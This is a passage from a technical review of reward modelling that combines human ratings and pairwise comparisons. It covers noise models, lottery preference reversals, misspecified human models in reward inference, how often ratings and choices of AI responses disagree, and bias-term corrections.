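Other recent work does use a joint likelihood. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025) adapts Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' method to compressed video, replacing Thurstone's model with Bradley–Terry. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) ranks language models from comparisons and scores, and allows for differences in judges' severity. It raises the likelihood of the comparisons to the power ω and that of the scores to the power 1 − ω, with ω set at 0.5, so the two sources have the same relative weight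 as in an ordinary joint likelihood. Any other value of ω would give one source more weight than its noise model implies.

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary one at a neutral threshold c, which the model learns from the data. The probability of a rating t for item A is proportional to:

g(t) × exp(t × [r(A) − c])

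The function g describes the rating scale. Comparisons have a similar formula with their own function, so the noise can differ between ratings and comparisons. If g is a normal curve with variance s², the rating is normally distributed with mean s² × [r(A) − c] and variance s². This is the usual rating model in another form.

They found that, with a fixed budget, a mixture of ratings and comparisons could beat either one alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the system concentrated its comparisons on those items. This fits the information table above, because comparisons are most useful for items that are close together, as top items often are. Many top items may also already have the highest possible rating, so ratings could not separate them.

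Goldberger and Rudi reach a similar plan for picking the best few items from a large pool. Their method tends to start with ratings and move to comparisons as the leading items emerge. Comparisons also spread information between items. Suppose people prefer A to B, C to D, and then B to C. The last answer raises the estimate of B, and A's with it, and lowers the estimate of C, and D's with it. A later rating of B then affects the estimates of all four.

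An early version of the method collected too many ratings because it rewarded any fall in uncertainty. Ratings reveal how good the items are on average, which reduces uncertainty about every item's value but does not show which items are best. In simulations, the corrected method beat the few existing alternatives.

These simulations cannot test the assumption that choices and ratings share one value, because they generate both from the same true reward. The assumption is safest when people estimate a fact, such as the distance between two cities, and least certain when they say what they like.

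Other researchers let noise vary between people. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) learns a separate β for each worker along with the rewards. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead gives each rater some probability of making an informed judgement that follows the Bradley–Terry formula. This is close to adding a tremble. Both are useful if people differ in the kind of error they make, as Carbone and Hey found for lottery choices, but both models cover only comparisons.

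### Noise that depends on the option

The joint models resemble Hey, Morone and Schmidt's model of lottery choices and prices. They also share its main limitation, which is that a linear formula with a positive slope can't reverse the order of two items.

Many lottery models let noise vary between options, but most reward models do not. A reward model with a single noise standard deviation (σ), fitted to the stated values in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, would put σ at about £3.12 for both bets. Separate estimates would be £4.32 for the long shot and £0.88 for the safe bet.

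Thurstone's original model let noise differ between items. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues explain that researchers simplified it because its most general form always has more unknowns than equations. Their paper uses a version that, like most related modern models, gives every item the same amount of noise.

Some recent models let noise vary, but mostly for another reason. In Fageot and colleagues' model, ratings near the ends of the scale scatter less because they have less room to vary. For example, if the scale runs continuously from −1 to 1 and g is flat, an item at the threshold has an average rating of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.58, while an item 5 units above it averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.20. But the noise depends only on the item's value, so a P-bet and a $-bet of equal value would have equally noisy ratings.

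One of the six types of feedback in Metz and colleagues' work is closer to the lottery models. In it, the simulated person scores a cluster of similar situations. The noise in that score depends on the range of rewards in the cluster and can't take the score outside that range, much as Blavatskyy's errors can't take a lottery's value outside the range between its worst and best prizes. For ordinary ratings, the limits are the ends of the scale, 1 and 10, whatever the clip shows.

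Range-dependent noise may matter less for ratings than for prices, because every item on a ten-point scale has the same maximum, while lotteries have different top prizes. But people may be much less sure about some ratings than others, for example when rating a long answer on an unfamiliar subject, and a model with one σ for all ratings cannot represent this difference.

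## What happens when a systematic gap between ratings and choices is treated as noise?

A model that assumes the wrong amount of noise in people's answers will give some answers too much weight, but with enough data it will usually still rank the options correctly. The problem is more serious when ratings and choices centre on different values, because more data does not close the gap.

### Where the pooled answer ends up

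Suppose people's choices imply that option A is better than option B by d, while their ratings imply a difference of d − b. A model that assumes a single underlying value and gives the ratings a weight of w will estimate the difference as:

(1 − w)d + w(d − b) = d − wb

Random errors average out as the data grow, but the bias wb stays the same if the mix of ratings and choices does. More answers then only narrow the error bar around the wrong estimate. The model ranks the options in the wrong order once w exceeds d/b.

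In the experiment by Loomes and Pogrebna, the P-bet is ahead by £1.63 in the averages from choices (£8.18 against £6.55), while the $-bet is ahead by £9.45 in the averages from stated values (£18.32 against £8.87). The gap b is the sum of these differences, £11.08. When the two measures are pooled, the $-bet moves ahead once stated values get more than about 15% of the weight. With equal weights, it leads by £3.91.

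In a joint likelihood, the weights on choices and stated values depend on how noisy each is. For a person with these average values, whose stated values scatter as much as the participants' did on average, a model with one noise level for both bets would put σ at £3.12. Participants picked the P-bet in 80% of direct choices, which makes β about 0.85 per pound if the P-bet is £1.63 better. When fitted to equal numbers of choices and pairs of stated values (one value for each bet), the model estimates that the $-bet is better by £1.04. The 95% interval runs from £0.61 to £1.48 with 100 of each, and from £1.00 to £1.09 with 10,000 of each. The second interval is very narrow, but the estimate implies that this person picks the P-bet 29% of the time, compared with the participants' 80%.

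### A partial safeguard

That example fixed σ at the true scatter of the stated values. If the model estimates σ along with the rewards, it treats part of the gap as extra noise and so gives the stated values less weight. With equal numbers of choices and pairs of stated values, the estimate of σ rises from £3.12 to £5.93, and the P-bet's estimated reward stays £0.63 higher than the $-bet's.

The table shows how many pairs of stated values it takes to flip the ranking.

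| How the model sets σ | Pairs of stated values per 100 choices |
|---|---|
| Ignores it and simply adds the two losses | 3 |
| Fixes it at the true scatter (£3.12) | 53 |
| Estimates it along with the rewards | 173 |

Estimating σ helps a good deal, but a large enough number of biased values still outweighs the choices. With 500 pairs of values per 100 choices, the model estimates that the $-bet is worth about £6 more than the P-bet, and its estimate of σ falls back to £3.56. This is only slightly above the true noise in the stated values, so it doesn't reveal the bias. The bias shows up when the model's predictions are compared with the actual choices, because the model predicts that the person will pick the P-bet less than 1% of the time.

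These figures also assume that β is known from other choices. If it has to be estimated from the same answers, the safeguard can instead lead the fit to discount the choices. When β is zero, the model treats every choice as a coin flip, so the choices no longer constrain its values, which can then match the stated ones. In this example, a β of zero gives the best fit with as few as 17 pairs of values per 100 choices. The fit to the answers of Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 students had the same problem.

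The safeguard can also fail because of what the reward model can learn. A reward model for text predicts reward from features of the text rather than storing a separate reward for each response. Suppose people give dense responses an extra point when rating but ignore density when choosing. If the model cannot represent density, it will fit the extra points as scatter and raise σ. If it can, it will learn to add a point for density, fit the ratings without any extra noise, and give them full weight. Only choices between responses that differ in density can contradict this, and there may be few of them. The model will then also apply the bias to responses that nobody has judged.

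### How much does a wrong model of people matter?

Several general results show what happens when a system uses a false model of a person to learn a reward from their behaviour. Most concern demonstrations of a task, but the same problem arises with ratings and choices.

Behaviour alone does not show which part of it is error. In the Bradley–Terry formula, reversing the sign of every reward and of β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the same choices could come from someone who tends to pick what they like or from someone who tends to pick what they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that favouring simple explanations does not solve this, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. We therefore have to assume something about how people make mistakes. With lotteries,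 we have to assume that choices are closer to people's true preferences than prices are, or the reverse.

A slightly wrong assumption may cause a small or large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a result of each kind. In the bad case, a person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They constructed this case by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

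The reassuring result needs an extra condition, which is that the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least some amount c as the reward parameters change. Then:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones. As the model improves, the limit on the error falls in proportion.

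Hong and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game. They simulated people who underestimated randomness or overvalued immediate rewards. They also trained a program to imitate ten real players, who often crashed because they did not account properly for gravity. As the assumed model got closer to this program's behavior, the error in the inferred reward fell.

This result is less reassuring for a gap between ratings and choices. Suppose a person states the difference between two options with a constant bias of b and normal errors with standard deviation s. Then c is 1/s² and the divergence is b²/(2s²), so the theorem limits the squared error to b². The estimate could therefore be wrong by as much as the bias. With a bias of £11.08 and a true difference of £1.63, an error that large could reverse the ranking. Improving the model of people would reduce the error,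 but collecting more answers under the same model would not.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that even mild departures can cause large errors. This does not contradict the reassuring theorem from Hong and colleagues, which assumes both the curvature condition and that the data identify a single best reward. Hong and colleagues point out that real data may not identify one.

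Systematic errors do much less harm when the model accounts for them. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality damaged the inferred reward far more than the differences between one kind of irrationality and another did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. A robot that assumes they saw both infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good. Similarly, a model that accounted for how much people overprice long shots could learn a lot from their prices.

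### How often do ratings and choices of AI responses disagree?

Whether this matters for chatbots depends on how often ratings and choices of their responses disagree, and whether the disagreements lean in one direction. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) made an early attempt to measure this, using responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. People either rated single responses from 1 to 7 or compared two responses, picking the better one or calling them equal. The language model GPT-3.5 did the same tasks. The researchers then checked whether the ratings of the two responses in each pair agreed with the direct comparison.

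| Verdicts from ratings and comparisons | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both equal | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Winner in one, equal in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time, but most of those disagreements involve a tie. Ties are common on a seven-point scale because two responses of different quality can easily get the same score. Only the last row resembles a preference reversal. It makes up about a third of the pairs in which both methods produced a winner.

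Random error could explain much of the disagreement between ratings and choices in the 2023 data, which affected about a third of pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between AI responses after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If they switched in all the others, each choice was wrong about 20% of the time. Two methods with that error rate would contradict each other in 32% of pairs, almost exactly the share in the 2023 data.

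Random error explains the contradictions less well than it seems to, because Bansal and colleagues combined three people's answers for each verdict, which should cancel some of the error. If each person is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time, and two such majorities contradict each other in only 19% of pairs. Any contradictions beyond that could reflect a real difference between rating and choosing, or a difference between people, because 13 people gave the ratings and another 13 made the comparisons. Preference reversal experiments avoid this problem by giving both tasks to the same person.

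Another of their tests suggests that the form of the answer does not fully explain the gap between ratings and choices. They compared ratings of two responses shown side by side with ratings of the same responses shown separately. The two sets of ratings disagreed in 58% of 500 pairs, although both used the same scale.

### Does the disagreement have a direction?

Researchers cannot separate noise from bias using the disagreement rate alone. With lotteries, they can sort the options into P-bets and $-bets and see which way people reverse, but Bansal and colleagues' responses are labelled only 1 and 2. The cases where people's ratings and choices favoured opposite responses split 7.8% to 6.4% between the two directions. Because the labels are arbitrary, even an equal split would not rule out a strong bias towards, say, longer responses in one of the tasks.

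Length does not seem to explain the gap. In people's comparisons, the preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings did not rise with length. Density might be the reason, but the evidence is a few annotators' explanations, which the paper describes inconsistently. According to the abstract, people rate dense responses higher, but in the worked example, raters marked down a dense response that other people preferred in a comparison.

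Their next experiment gives a better hint of direction. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses, and people judged the chosen responses against those from an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0. If ratings were just noisier, both gains should have shrunk, but the comparison-trained model's gain should have stayed larger. With 553 test questions, however, each win rate has a standard error of up to about two points, so chance could explain the change of order.

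More recent studies have mostly used language models as judges, since these are cheap to question repeatedly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each and to rate each response separately 50 times. On average, 13.6% of comparisons went against the judge's own majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. On a ten-point scale, the average ratings of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

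Yagubyan takes this as a sign that comparisons can exaggerate very small differences, because neither judge's ratings significantly favoured one set of responses overall. But that test would miss real differences if they favoured the first response in some pairs and the second in others. Averages of 50 ratings are also precise enough to detect quite small gaps. A judge that slightly prefers one response may pick it nearly every time without contradicting its ratings.

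*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) supports this reading with a larger comparison. GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100, yet 59.8% of 7,000 pairs received tied scores. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, a reference standard favoured one response. When asked to compare these pairs directly, GPT-5 picked a winner 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of its verdicts were correct. The comparisons recovered information that the scores had lost, and this loss is a different problem from bias.

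This makes published inconsistency rates hard to interpret. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, counts as inconsistent any case where two responses get equal scores but one wins the comparison. A coarser scale would therefore produce more inconsistencies even if the judge's opinion never changed. Scores also vary across repeated ratings of the same response. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that at least one in five of these ratings differed from the judge's most common score. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), the comparisons that contribute most to inconsistency rates are often those that matter least for the final ranking.

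Other studies compare each method with an outside standard. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) converted models' scores into pairwise verdicts and found that scoring and direct comparison did not differ significantly in their agreement with the reference labels (p = 0.073 and 0.188 in two sets of comparisons). This result does not rule out a directional gap, because two methods can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

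*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found a correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores of texts and scores inferred from human comparisons. That is far above the 0.165 that Loomes and Pogrebna found between the two kinds of value for the $-bet. Scoring a text may therefore be closer to comparing texts than pricing a lottery is to choosing one. A high correlation could still hide a bias affecting one type of text.

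*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest claim that people's inconsistencies are systematic and lean in particular directions, based on two datasets of human ratings. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. However, the study compared ratings with other ratings, not with choices. Inconsistent people may also hold different views from everyone else, so removing them may change whose opinions count as well as how noisy the data are.

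None of these studies had the same people rate and compare the same AI responses repeatedly, then sorted the disagreements between ratings and choices by a feature of the responses. Ratings and choices often disagree, but without such a study we don't know how much of the disagreement would remain after averaging the repeated judgments.

### Giving each method its own offset

The simplest correction is to let all ratings be too high or too low by the same amount. This helps when a judge overrates everything, a problem that *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) studies in models that judge search results. When two of these models compared passages directly, one picked the worse passage only 6% of the time and the other only 10%. In most of their other failures, the verdict changed when the passages swapped places.

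To estimate an offset, we need choices between the rated items and something of known value, such as a sure sum of money. In the lottery averages, stated values exceed choice-based values by £11.77 for the $-bet and £0.69 for the P-bet, so the best single offset is £6.23. Subtracting it from both stated values leaves the $-bet £9.45 ahead, as before.

### Letting the bias depend on the option

To remove a preference reversal, the correction has to be larger for some options than for others. A model could allow for this by adding a bias term to the ratings:

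rating of A = r(A) + γ × f(A) + error

Here f(A) is a feature that may distort ratings, such as a lottery's top prize or a response's density, and γ is the size of the distortion. The model predicts choices from r alone.

Estimating γ requires choices between options that differ in f, since we can't tell from ratings alone whether people value the feature or merely overrate it. We also have to assume that people rate some other feature without bias. Suppose an extra unit of accuracy adds 1 point to a response's rating and an extra unit of density adds 1.5. In choices, where we observe only β times the reward, the effects are 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for density. Two accounts fit these data perfectly. If ratings of accuracy are unbiased, β is 0.8, density is truly worth 0.5 points, and people overrate it by 1 point. If ratings of density are unbiased instead, β is about 0.27, accuracy is truly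 worth 3 points, and people underrate it by 2.

If every option has its own bias term, we can't learn anything about the rewards from the ratings. The bias has to follow a pattern shared by many options, which we can test on options that we did not use to estimate it. One such pattern is that people adjust too little from the top prize. If we apply the 74% adjustment for the 0.3 chance of £40 to the other pair of bets, the average stated value of the $-bet falls from £18.32 to £7.19, and that of the P-bet falls from £8.87 to £7.77. The P-bet then has the higher value, which matches people's choices.

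This correction works on averages, but a single adjustment rate may not suit both long shots and safe bets for any one person. A system that learns one person's preferences would need that person's choices to estimate their bias. For AI responses, we would first have to find out which features distort ratings. We could vary a feature and see whether ratings or comparisons change more. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) takes this approach with model judges, using distracting features and instructions that a program can check were followed.

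### Asking again

In the lottery example, repeated pricing would show that σ is £3.12. If the joint fit then requires a σ of £5.93, something other than random error must be making the two methods give different results.

Fixing σ at £3.12 while still assuming a single value would make matters worse, because the biased answers would regain their full weight. In the table of thresholds, the ranking then flips at 53 pairs of values per 100 choices instead of 173. The better noise estimate helps only if the model also has a bias term to absorb the gap.

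Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether people give the same rating on different occasions and when the wording changes, but they acknowledge that such checks miss some problems. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable. Filtering out inconsistent people would keep that person and might remove others whose errors would have averaged out.

To estimate γ separately from the noise, researchers therefore need the same people to repeat both tasks. Even then, γ counts as a bias in ratings only if the reward is defined as whatever predicts choices. Defining it as whatever predicts ratings would fit the same answers and treat the choices as biased.
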